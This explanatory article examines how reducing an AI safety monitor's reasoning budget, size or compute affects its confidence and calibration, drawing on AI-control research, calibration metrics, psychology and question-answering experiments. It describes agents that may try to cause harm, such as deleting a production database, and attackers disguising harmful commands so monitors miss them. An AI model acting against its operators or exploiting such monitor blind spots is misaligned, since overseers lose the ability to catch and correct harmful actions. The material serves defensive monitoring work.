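# How Cutting an AI Safety Monitor's Time or Compute Affects Its Confidence

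## What a monitor's confidence is and how its budget gets cut

An AI safety monitor is a model or classifier that reads another AI system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and scores them for harm. Companies use monitors because their AI systems produce far more text and take far more actions than people could review, and a small part of that activity can do real damage. The score determines whether the activity is allowed, blocked, or sent to a stronger monitor or a person.

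Many monitors screen chat, usually with a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned to label text safe or unsafe. As Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, the guard model checks the user's message and the system's reply, and the product refuses or blocks anything it labels unsafe.

Other monitors watch agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve such steps one by one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and there were so many that users stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether the riskier actions can run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)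 announced in August that auto mode would become the default on four of the company's subscription plans. Developers also monitor their own models during training and internal use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers, from small detectors inside the model to an investigative agent and, finally, people.

Research on AI control asks how to deploy an agent safely even if the agent is trying to cause harm. An operator who suspects a powerful model may not want another powerful model to monitor it. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026) summarises the standard answer, in which a weaker model rates every action for suspicion and people audit the few that it rates highest. The weaker model is called a trusted monitor, meaning that its operator is confident it will not itself act against them, often because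 it is smaller or older. Some monitors are therefore deliberately weak even before their budget is cut.

### Why time and money run short

A monitor has to check everything, or nearly everything, because nobody knows in advance which actions will be harmful. It therefore adds continuous overhead to the whole system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts this overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it).

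A monitor's delay can be a bigger problem than its price. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes time. *The Agent Knew* (2026) timed one such monitor, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, at 33 seconds per call. The three agents it monitored took about 6, 9 and 30 seconds per turn. If each action had to wait for the monitor's verdict, the slowest agent would take about twice as long and the fastest more than six times as long. Ferrao and Kumar built a much faster monitor, with 4 billion parameters and no written reasoning, which scores a typical record of an agent's work in 48 milliseconds on a high-end chip.

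An operator can also let the agent continue while the check runs, or check only periodically. *Cadence* (2026), which reviews such designs for coding agents, notes that a serious mistake can become an unrecoverable failure before the inspection finishes. If an agent deletes a production database, for example, a monitor that reaches its verdict half a minute late can only report the deletion, not prevent it.

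There is constant pressure to make each check cheaper, mostly by cutting the reasoning budget, which is the amount of text a model may generate as reasoning before giving its verdict.

### The score and the confidence

A monitor usually returns a suspicion score, a number for how likely the case is to be harmful. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its own verdict being right. If the suspicion score is a probability p, and the verdict is "harmful" whenever p exceeds one half, then confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. A score of 0.97 therefore means 97% confidence that the case is harmful, a score of 0.03 means 97% confidence that it is harmless, and only scores near 0.5 mean low confidence.

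A low suspicion score means the monitor is confident that a case is harmless, but people easily mistake it for low confidence. The error that should worry an operator most is a score of 0.03 on a harmful case, because the monitor is confident and wrong, and the case goes to the bottom of the review queue, where nobody will look.

There are two common ways to get the number out of a language model. One reads it off the model's internal preferences between label words. Just before it writes a word, a language model has a raw value, called a logit, for every word it might write next. The operator sets up the prompt so that the next word must be the verdict, takes the logits for the two labels, say "safe" and "unsafe", and turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

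p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

This token-based score (a token is a word or piece of a word) depends only on the difference between the two logits. Equal logits give 0.5, a lead of 2 for "unsafe" gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. To compute the score with reasoning, *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) lets the model finish its reasoning, appends the opening of the verdict field, and reads the logits there. Without reasoning, it appends the same opening straight after the prompt. The two scores mean slightly different things, because the score with reasoning is the probability of the label given both the case and the argument the model has just written. If that argument ends in "this is unsafe", the other word gets little probability.

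The other way is to ask the model to state a confidence score in its written answer, which is called verbalized confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models choose one of ten grades, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". This method needs no access to logits, which the sellers of closed models usually withhold. Its weakness is that the scores are coarse. One of the models tested, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, put more than 80% of its answers to a set of trivia questions into just two of the ten grades, and scores that vary so little don't help much in sorting cases.

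A stated number may also measure the wrong thing. Some monitors rate suspicion from 0 to 10, and a 6 could mean "probably a serious attack" or "certainly a minor breach". Ferrao and Kumar scored the same untrained 9-billion-parameter model in two ways on six tests of agent monitoring. Scores read from two label words reached 0.698 on a scale where a perfect monitor gets 1, while ratings from 0 to 10 reached 0.486. Ferrao and Kumar suspect that the ratings did worse because they mix confidence with severity, but ties on the eleven-point scale could also account for part of the gap.

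### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right. Among all the verdicts a well-calibrated monitor gives at 90% confidence, nine in ten are correct. No single verdict can show this, so researchers sort verdicts into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by group size:

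ECE = sum over groups of (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a monitor gives 100 verdicts, 80 at 95% confidence and 20 at 65%. Of the first 80, 64 are right, which is 80%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. Of the other 20, 13 are right, which is 65%, so there is no gap. ECE weights each gap by its group's share of the verdicts, which gives 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. Liu and colleagues treat anything above 0.10 as poor. The monitor in this example was too sure, but the ECE alone doesn't show that because the formula drops the sign of each gap.

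ECE also doesn't measure whether a monitor is more confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones. A monitor that attached 77% confidence to each of those same 100 verdicts would have an ECE of zero, since 77 of them are right, but its confidence would be useless for picking out the 23 mistakes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this kind of ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. In calibration studies, the positives are right answers and the negatives are wrong ones; in detection studies, they are harmful and harmless cases. An AUROC of 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong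 one, and lower is better.

The table applies all three to the same 100 verdicts, changing only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence on the 80 / on the 20 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC (right against wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 65% | 0.12 | 0.192 | 0.57 |
| 80% / 65% | 0 | 0.174 | 0.57 |
| 77% / 77% | 0 | 0.177 | 0.50 |

The calibration error disappears between the first row and the second, but the AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor can therefore rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a monitor gives every harmful case a suspicion score of 0.40 and every harmless case 0.30. It ranks the cases perfectly, but its scores are badly wrong as probabilities, and a threshold of 0.5 would catch nothing. A monitor can also give accurate verdicts with poorly calibrated confidence. Liu and colleagues tested the guard model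 WildGuard on a set of jailbreak prompts (messages written to slip past a model's safeguards) and found that it scored 92.8% on F1, a standard measure of detection, but had an ECE of 34.9%.

An operator who only wants the day's hundred most suspicious cases doesn't need good calibration, but one who has a rule such as "send anything below 80% confidence to a person" does. Operators can also run into trouble if they tune a threshold on one version of a monitor and then run a version with less time or compute. Even if both versions rank cases in exactly the same order, a shift in the scores changes how many cases cross the threshold.

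### Rare harm and the top of the scale

All these averages can mislead when harm is rare. Suppose 10 actions in 100,000 are harmful. A monitor that calls every action harmless with 99.99% confidence is right 99.99% of the time and perfectly calibrated, but it catches none of the 10 harmful actions.

If a monitor checks 100,000 actions a day and flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, against at most ten real cases. At 10% it raises about 10,000, which is more than any review team reads. False alarms also cause problems when no person reviews them. Ferrao and Kumar point out that coding agents stop and ask the user after repeated blocks, so wrong blocks halt autonomous work. An operator can therefore use a monitor only at the very top of its suspicion scale, where there are very few false positives.

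Recall at 1% false positives is the share of harmful cases a monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of the harmless ones. It can be far from the headline accuracy. Chegini and colleagues tested a fine-tuned guard model with 8 billion parameters that reasons before giving its verdict. On XSTest, one of their nine safety tests, the model caught 97.4% of the unsafe cases at the ordinary threshold of 0.5, while flagging 17.9% of the safe ones. When they tightened the threshold to allow only 1% false positives, it caught none, because more than 1% of the safe cases had scored at least as high as the highest-scoring unsafe case.

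This is why a change in confidence matters even if accuracy holds steady. If a few harmless cases move from 0.7 to 0.99, accuracy and AUROC will hardly change, but the shift can make the monitor useless in the only score range the operator relies on.

### Ways to cut the budget

An operator who wants cheaper checks has several things to cut, and they are not interchangeable.

- Turn written reasoning off. With some models this takes only an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, after which the model goes straight to its answer. Both Yoon and colleagues and Chegini and colleagues switch reasoning off this way.
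- Choose a lower reasoning setting, where the model offers one. The model still reasons, usually at less length, and decides for itself where to stop.
- Cut the reasoning off partway and demand the verdict there, which is truncation. Here the model does not choose the stopping point, so the cut may fall just before it would have noticed its mistake.
- Use a smaller model, with or without reasoning.
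- Replace the separate monitor with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text. If the agent's own activations are available, the extra cost is close to nothing: *The Agent Knew* reports 9 to 19 microseconds for such a reading.
- Take fewer samples. Some operators run the same check several times and treat the level of agreement as the confidence. Five runs can split three to two; a single run cannot disagree with itself.
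- Judge before the output is complete. OpenAI's activation classifiers run at every token the model produces, so their early scores rest on a sentence, or a plan, that has barely begun.

Many deployed systems combine these in a cascade, where a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes some cases to one that uses more.

The first three cuts reduce thinking time but keep the same model and evidence. A smaller model or a probe changes what does the judging, and an early verdict removes part of the evidence. No mechanism forces a language model's label probabilities to become less confident after any of these cuts, although we would expect a good judge to be less sure. A probability of 0.97 looks the same whether it came after two thousand words of reasoning or none.

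Experiments are needed to show whether the score still falls when a budget cut makes the monitor less accurate. Suppose a monitor is right on 90% of its verdicts, at 90% confidence, and a cut lowers its accuracy to 75%. If its confidence also falls to 75%, the operator can see the loss, and a rule that escalates every verdict below 80% confidence will catch those verdicts. If confidence stays at 90%, the rule never fires, and 25 in every 100 verdicts are wrong but reported at 90% confidence. Confidence could also fall further than accuracy, in which case the operator would get second opinions on verdicts that didn't need them.

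Even if the monitor's average confidence fell by the right amount, that would not be enough for an operator to decide which cases to escalate. Confidence also has to fall more on the cases where the missing reasoning would have changed the verdict than on the rest.

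## What theory predicts when a judgement is cut short

In psychologists' standard account of hurried decisions, a judge who has to stop early has less evidence and should be less sure. A newer theory of language models predicts that long reasoning inflates confidence, so cutting it short could bring confidence closer to actual accuracy. The theories differ on whether further reasoning adds evidence about the case or only text supporting the first guess.

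### Deciding by accumulating evidence

In an evidence-accumulation model, the judge adds up small, noisy pieces of evidence, each of which moves the total up or down. The judge answers when the total reaches an upper or lower boundary, or when time runs out. For a monitor, a higher total favours "harmful". After time t, the total averages +vt for harmful cases and −vt for harmless ones, where v is the average push per unit of time. Random error scatters the totals around those averages with a standard deviation of √t. The gap between the averages grows faster than the scatter, so judgements improve with time, but four times as much evidence only doubles the gap relative to the scatter.

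The model also determines what the judge should believe. This is easiest to write in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the case is harmful to the probability that it is harmless. (For a token-based score, the log-odds are the "harmful" label's logit minus the "harmless" label's.) If harmful and harmless cases are equally common, the correct log-odds are 2v times the running total. Early on, the total is usually close to zero, so the correct probability is close to one half. An ideal judge who stops early is therefore less sure on average, but just as well calibrated as one who takes longer.

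*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) draws on the more general Bayesian rule that an ideal reasoner's expected future belief equals its current belief. If a judge at 70% expects further thought to raise that to 80% on average, it should already be at 80%. So an ideal judge can't predict which way more reasoning will move its belief, and stopping early introduces no bias in either direction.

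Longer deliberation doesn't always go with better answers, though. *Evidence or Confidence*, a paper on a related accumulation model, distinguishes two patterns. People given more time for a task answer more accurately on average, but among decisions made under the same conditions, the slower ones tend to be less accurate because hard cases take longer to reach a boundary. If a monitor's verdicts are most accurate where its reasoning was shortest, that may only be because easy cases finish early. An operator could easily misread this pattern as evidence that hard cases can be cut short without losing accuracy.

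People are more confident in some decisions than others, but the simplest version of the model doesn't account for this. It predicts equal confidence in every decision, because each one comes when the total reaches the same boundary. In Pleskac and Busemeyer's two-stage model, published in 2010, evidence keeps arriving after the choice, and confidence depends on the total a little later. Confidence is high if the total has climbed further by then and low if it has slipped back.

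Hellmann (2023) fitted the two-stage model and several rivals to people's choices, response times and confidence in two vision experiments. In the only model that fitted acceptably, confidence depends on both the evidence for the choice and a parallel estimate of how easy the stimulus is to make out. People therefore seem to estimate the quality of their evidence separately. A monitor's two label logits may not contain an equivalent estimate.

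### What people do with little evidence

An ideal judge scales confidence to the amount of evidence, but people do this only in part. Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990) reports his work with Dale Griffin, which separates the strength of evidence (how far it leans one way) from its weight (how much of it there is). Suppose a coin favours one side three times in five, and you want to know which side. Four heads in five spins and ten heads in seventeen both put heads ahead by three, so both justify 77% confidence that the coin favours heads. But four in five looks far more lopsided. In Tversky's experiments, people were overconfident when a small sample leaned heavily one way and underconfident when a large sample leaned only slightly.

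The same happened with evidence that nobody could count. Students who didn't know each other talked for five minutes, then predicted their own and their partner's moves in a game where each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. They were about equally confident in both, at 84% for themselves and 83% for their partner, but they were right 81% of the time about themselves and 68% of the time about their partner. In five minutes they had formed a vivid impression of their partner but learned little, and they based their confidence on the impression.

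Direct experiments on time pressure mostly find that it lowers confidence. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* gave people visual pattern puzzles with no time limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. Compared with unlimited time, the 10-minute limit lowered accuracy by 0.59 standard deviations and confidence by 0.69. Even the 20-minute limit, which left most people enough time to finish comfortably, lowered both. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, reducing time pressure from high to low raised people's confidence in their answers by 46%.

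In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, time pressure had no significant overall effect on the confidence of nurses and nursing students, but it made them more confident on easy cases and less confident on difficult ones. The rise on easy cases doesn't fit an ideal accumulator, which should never be more confident on average after seeing less evidence. Confidence may have risen because people take their own speed as a sign that a case is easy.

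These results favour the accumulation model as a description of people, but they transfer poorly to monitors. A person working under a time limit knows about it and can allow for it, whereas an operator can turn off a language model's reasoning without mentioning it in the prompt. Tversky's students are probably the closer comparison, because nothing about the task drew their attention to how little information they had.

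### What a budget cut does to a fixed threshold

A small worked example shows what is at stake for an operator. Let z be the evidence a monitor has about a case when it gives its verdict, measured in units of its own random error. In harmful cases z follows a bell curve centred on +d/2, and in harmless cases it follows one centred on −d/2, both with variance 1. The distance d is how well the monitor separates the two kinds of case. If both are equally common, the right suspicion score is

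p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d·z))

Suppose d is 2 at full budget. The operator wants at most 1% false positives, which requires a threshold of 0.934 on the suspicion score. The monitor then catches 37% of harmful cases. Now the operator cuts the budget so that the monitor gets a quarter of the evidence, which halves d to 1 in the accumulation model.

A calibrated monitor uses the new d to turn z into a score, so the same z now gives a score nearer to one half. An unadjusted monitor still uses d = 2, so the same z gives the same score as before, even though it is now weaker evidence.

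| | Full budget | Cut, calibrated | Cut, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives at threshold 0.934 | 1% | 0.08% | 3.4% |
| Harmful cases caught at 0.934 | 37% | 1.6% | 20% |
| Harmful cases caught after resetting the threshold to 1% false positives | 37% | 9% | 9% |
| Verdicts that are right (cut-off at 0.5) | 84% | 69% | 69% |
| Average confidence | 84% | 69% | 80% |
| Verdicts below 80% confidence | 33% | 78% | 46% |
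| Errors among the remaining verdicts | 7% | 14% | 22% |

Calibration doesn't protect an operator who leaves the threshold at 0.934. After the cut, the calibrated monitor hardly ever scores that high because it hardly ever has enough evidence to justify such a score. It catches 1.6% of harmful cases, and its false alarms per 100,000 harmless actions drop from 1,000 to about 80, so an operator could mistake the lack of alarms for a lack of harmful activity. The unadjusted monitor is less well calibrated, but at the same threshold it catches 20% of harmful cases, with about 3,400 false alarms per 100,000 harmless actions.

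The rule "send anything below 80% confidence to a person" gives the opposite result. The calibrated monitor sends 78% of its verdicts to a person, which requires a lot of human review but makes the loss visible. The unadjusted monitor sends 46%, and 22% of the verdicts it keeps are wrong. Its average confidence has fallen from 84% to 80%, while accuracy has fallen by 15 points, so an operator who checked only that confidence went down after the cut would be wrongly reassured.

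The operator can correct the unadjusted scores by halving their log-odds, since every log-odds value is exactly twice what it should be. A reported 0.934, for example, becomes the correct 0.79. This correction does not change the order of the cases, and it requires only a set of labelled cases scored at the new budget. An operator who only needs a threshold can skip the correction and reset the threshold on those same cases.

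With the smaller budget, both monitors are worse at separating harmful cases from harmless ones. Their AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76, and at a 1% false positive rate each catches 9% of harmful cases instead of 37%. Rescaling the scores can't reverse this loss, because they no longer contain the information needed to separate those cases. The operator has to restore the budget or get evidence from somewhere else.

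The example assumes that harmful and harmless cases are equally common and that the cut weakens the evidence equally on every case. The first assumption is not essential. When harm is rare, an ideal monitor adds the same constant to every case's log-odds, before and after the cut, so the threshold changes but the first three rows of the table stay the same. The second assumption matters more. If the cut left short, simple cases untouched and weakened the evidence mostly on long ones, the distortion would differ from case to case and no single correction would fix it.

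### When reasoning reinforces the first guess

The accumulation model also assumes that each piece of evidence is new, meaning that, given the truth about the case, the error in one piece doesn't help predict the error in the next. Written reasoning doesn't meet this assumption, because all the facts are in the prompt from the start and the language model generates each sentence from the prompt and the sentences it has already written. If an early sentence leans towards "harmless", later ones may only elaborate on it, and treating them all as separate evidence would count one guess many times.

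Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn this worry into a theory, the hypothesis lock-in model. It has three steps:

1. The language model draws an initial hypothesis from what it already believes. In practice, the first few words of its reasoning play this part.
2. It writes the reasoning word by word, each word conditioned on the question, the hypothesis and everything written so far. Text that agrees with the hypothesis is therefore likely, and text that contradicts it is unlikely.
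3. It gives an answer and a confidence, based on the whole text.

Hiremath and Hiremath derive three propositions from these steps. First, confidence rises with the length of the reasoning, because longer text contains more agreement with the hypothesis and the model's confidence rises with that agreement. Second, the gap between confidence and accuracy widens, because the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Third, beyond some budget, accuracy stays roughly flat while confidence keeps rising.

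Suppose the first guess is right 70% of the time, and the model reports 70% confidence after a few sentences but 95% after several pages. Accuracy is still 70%, so the extra reasoning has only added a calibration error of 0.25. Cutting such a monitor's reasoning short would improve its calibration without reducing its accuracy.

The full theory predicts that as the reasoning budget grows, ECE follows a U-shape, falling to a minimum at some critical budget B* and then rising. The three propositions cover only the rise. Hiremath and Hiremath attribute the fall to early reasoning correcting surface errors, but in the strict version of their model reasoning never corrects anything, because the first guess settles whether the answer is right. The strict version can still produce a U if the model starts out underconfident. With accuracy fixed at 70%, for example, confidence could climb from 60%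 through 70% to 95%, and ECE would go from 0.10 to zero to 0.25. Cutting the budget below B* would reduce accuracy if early reasoning corrects errors, but in the strict version it would only make the monitor underconfident.

The theory has other weak points. It assumes that confidence tracks the text's internal agreement. Hiremath and Hiremath also accept that real models sometimes revise their first hypothesis partway through, and their small experiment did not produce a U-shaped curve.

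Still, the mechanism is plausible, and psychologists have found something like it in people. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to choose an answer and write down a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only writing reasons against the answer made people's confidence match their accuracy more closely. They concluded that confidence depends on the amount and strength of the evidence for the chosen answer, so people give too little weight to evidence against it unless something prompts them to think of it.

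He and colleagues looked for the same tendency in language models. Their test follows from the rule about ideal reasoners. They had a second model read each step of the reasoning and rate the belief it expressed from 0 to 1, and then they regressed the change in belief on the belief before it:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

For an ideal reasoner, M is zero. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 will on average move 0.06 further up (or less far down) in one step than a belief that starts at 0.2. He and colleagues call this pattern entrenchment. They tested six models with three system prompts on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations that used step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on the papers and 0.103 on the opinions. Asking the models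 to think critically barely lowered M, which averaged 0.072 over all the experiments with that request and 0.075 with no system prompt.

That is good evidence that these models are not ideal judges, but weaker evidence for lock-in. M would also be positive if a model started out too cautious and its reasoning then correctly moved it to a firmer view. Cutting that reasoning short would make the model underconfident, whereas under lock-in a cut would make it less overconfident. The forecasting results lean towards lock-in, because forecasts were less accurate when changes in belief were more predictable. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, also found that deeper reasoning made models more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. But He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which is how developers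 train most current reasoning models. Nor is any of their three subject areas much like deciding whether an agent's command is an attack.

### What would count against each theory

The accumulation model makes two different predictions, depending on whether the judge scales confidence to the evidence, and lock-in makes another.

| Theory | As the budget shrinks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
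| Accumulation, confidence scaled to the evidence | Accuracy and confidence fall together, and ECE stays near zero | A gap between confidence and accuracy that changes with the budget |
| Accumulation, confidence not scaled down | Accuracy falls faster than confidence, and ECE rises | Confidence that falls as fast as accuracy, or faster |
| Lock-in, starting from a long budget | Confidence falls, accuracy barely changes, and ECE falls until B* | Long reasoning that keeps correcting wrong first answers, or lowers confidence in them |

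An uneven curve from a small experiment is almost no evidence for lock-in, because chance alone often produces one. Suppose a researcher measures ECE at four budgets, its true value is the same at all of them, and the measurements differ only by chance. Six of the 24 possible orderings of the measurements form a U, so a U would appear one time in four. A curve that rises in one place and falls in another would appear 11 times in 12.

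Hiremath and Hiremath also treat a wrong answer that persists from a short budget to a longer one as support for their theory. But an accumulator would also keep its wrong answer on a misleading case. If an attacker disguises a harmful command so that nearly every detail looks routine, most of the evidence points to "harmless", and a monitor that weighs it all correctly will become more confident in the wrong verdict the longer it runs. Attackers choose their cases, so safety monitors are likely to face more misleading ones than a trivia test contains.

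A better test runs the same cases at several budgets and looks at those where the monitor's first verdict was wrong. New evidence favours the truth on average, so an ideal judge's average confidence in these wrong verdicts must fall as it reasons further, though it may become surer of some of them. Under lock-in, average confidence in the wrong verdicts rises with further reasoning.

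## Question-answering experiments that change the reasoning budget

Most of the experiments that could test these predictions use trivia, maths problems and puzzles rather than safety cases, because an answer key lets researchers mark thousands of answers easily. The results seem at first to conflict. Two teams found in 2025 that models judge their own answers better after long reasoning, while a third found that more reasoning makes a model overconfident.

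### Models with and without long reasoning

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, all of about 32 billion parameters, with counterparts that do not reason at length. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions, and the other four contain hard multiple-choice questions. Every model was instructed to work out an answer, assess its confidence in it, then pick one of the ten confidence grades, so the counterparts also wrote out some reasoning. The experiment therefore compares a short, direct explanation with what Yoon and colleagues call slow thinking, in which a model doubts its answer, tries others and backtracks.

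By their count, the reasoning models did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their full results contain a fourth exception, a reasoning model whose ECE on one set of maths questions was worse than its counterpart's (0.105 against 0.094). More accurate answers don't explain the gain. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen was right slightly less often than its counterpart (49% against 52%), but its ECE was better (0.195 against 0.297).

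*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference between separate models. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The models also differ in many ways besides how long they reason.

Qwen3-32B is the best comparison for an operator who wants to turn reasoning off, because it is a single model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. However, its main results are unreliable. With reasoning on, its figures match those of another model, QwQ, to three decimals on all six question sets. Two different models would not produce that match, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Without those six comparisons, and counting the fourth exception, the reasoning models do better in 26 of the remaining 30.

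Yoon and colleagues also repeated the factual questions with two other ways of stating confidence. In those tests, Qwen3's accuracy rose by at most 3.5 points when thinking was on.

| How Qwen3 stated its confidence | Questions | ECE, thinking off / on | AUROC, thinking off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| In words only | TriviaQA | 0.169 / 0.079 | 0.673 / 0.778 |
| In words only | NonambigQA | 0.370 / 0.246 | 0.600 / 0.710 |
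| As a plain number | TriviaQA | 0.238 / 0.169 | 0.739 / 0.808 |
| As a plain number | NonambigQA | 0.379 / 0.380 | 0.659 / 0.725 |

Thinking improved the ranking of right answers over wrong ones in all four rows, but it improved calibration in only three. The exception also appears in models other than Qwen3. When models stated their confidence as a plain number on NonambigQA, the reasoning model had the higher ECE in three of the four pairs Yoon and colleagues tested, with a rise from 0.217 to 0.306 in one pair. AUROC was still higher for the reasoning model in every pair. Turning reasoning off is therefore likely to make a monitor's confidence less useful for identifying its mistakes. Whether calibration also gets worse depends partly on how the monitor has to express its confidence.

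### What the reasoning contributes

To see when calibration improves, Yoon and colleagues stopped each model at every tenth of its reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence grade. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as they reasoned. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

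They then took R1-Distill-Qwen's finished reasoning, removed one ingredient at a time, and asked the same model to answer again from what was left. Another model, GPT-4.1, edited out the hedging phrases and the alternatives. These are the results on NonambigQA:

| Reasoning left for the model to use | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
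| Without hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking left accuracy intact but made calibration almost as bad as it was with no reasoning. This resembles Koriat and colleagues' finding that people's calibration improved only when they wrote reasons against an answer. An operator who shortens a monitor's reasoning by asking for a brief justification of its verdict may well lose the arguments against that verdict first.

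The first and last rows also suggest that confidence rises when reasoning is removed. This model rarely reported less than 55% confidence, so nearly all of its calibration error was probably overconfidence. If so, its average confidence was about 69% with full reasoning (49.1 accuracy plus 19.5 calibration error) and about 82% with none (45.7 plus 35.9). Removing the reasoning therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 points and raised estimated confidence by about 13. Accumulation and lock-in both imply that confidence should fall when reasoning is cut, so neither explains this rise. The most likely explanation is that, without reasoning, the model has not written down any alternatives that could make it doubt its answer.

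A weakness of the editing experiment is that cutting the alternatives leaves a one-sided argument, which may lead the model to report high confidence regardless of any other information it has learned. The result shows that stated confidence depends on whether the text contains alternatives, but not that the model needed to discover them by reasoning.

Slow thinking doesn't require special training, though. Yoon and colleagues showed three ordinary models three examples of it, and calibration improved in all of them. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126, and the other two models' ECE fell by 0.04 to 0.05. An operator using an ordinary model as a monitor could try the same thing, but the outputs would be longer.

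Yoon and colleagues made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to the end of its finished reasoning, but this did not reliably improve calibration. They concluded that the quality of reasoning matters more than the quantity. If that holds for monitors, an operator could shorten a very long chain of reasoning without harming calibration, as long as the monitor still has room to consider the opposite verdict. The benefit of slow thinking also grew with model size, so cutting a small monitor's reasoning may harm its calibration less.

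### Setting the length of the reasoning

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but controlled exactly how much it wrote. They chose 270 questions, mostly maths and factual recall, and set reasoning budgets from zero to about 3,500 tokens. When the model reached the budget, they ended its reasoning. When it finished early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. After reasoning, the model gave its answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

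With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56), and about 40% of its answers were right. A budget of 100 to 500 tokens, no more than a page of text, raised AUROC to 0.80 and accuracy to 63%.

| | Accuracy, no reasoning / 200 tokens | AUROC, no reasoning / 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 51% / 53% | 0.66 / 0.84 |
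| Maths questions | 27% / 56% | 0.59 / 0.73 |

The factual questions are more informative because reasoning hardly changed how often the model was right, since it either remembered the fact or didn't. But with 200 tokens of reasoning, its confidence was a far better indicator of whether it had remembered the fact. An operator who tested a shorter budget by checking only accuracy would have seen almost no loss on these questions.

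Podolak and Verma think the model has no internal measure of its uncertainty, and that its final confidence percentage summarises the possible answers it wrote down while reasoning. They tested this in two ways. First, they asked the model each question ten times without reasoning, grouped the answers by meaning and measured their spread. The spread identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88, although only 37% of the most common answers were right. The ten answers together used about as many tokens as one answer with 200 tokens of reasoning. Second, they gave the longest chains of reasoning to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict the final answer from the text alone. The spread of its predictions identified wrong answers about as well as the original model's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851.

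These tests support the idea that most of the useful information in the model's stated confidence is also in its written reasoning, but they don't rule out that the model has other information about its own uncertainty. On factual questions, its confidence was better than chance even without reasoning, and a model may hold information internally that it doesn't express as a percentage.

The model was still overconfident with the longer budget. Its average confidence stayed at about 95% on right answers and fell to about 80% on wrong ones. With 63% of answers right, its overall average confidence was about 89%, or 26 points above its accuracy. The longer budget did improve the separation between right and wrong answers. A rule that escalates every verdict below 80% confidence would still do badly, because average confidence on wrong answers is about 80%. Escalating the least confident fifth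 of verdicts would work much better, but a budget cut would weaken that rule first.

The fall in confidence on wrong answers also counts against lock-in, which predicts a rise. The test is imperfect because the set of wrong answers differs between long and short budgets. Reasoning corrects the easier maths mistakes, leaving harder questions on which we would expect lower confidence anyway. This problem is smaller for the factual questions, where accuracy hardly changed and the ranking still improved.

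### Gemini and the climate statements

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label many of their findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them, with reasoning budgets from zero to 24,576 tokens.

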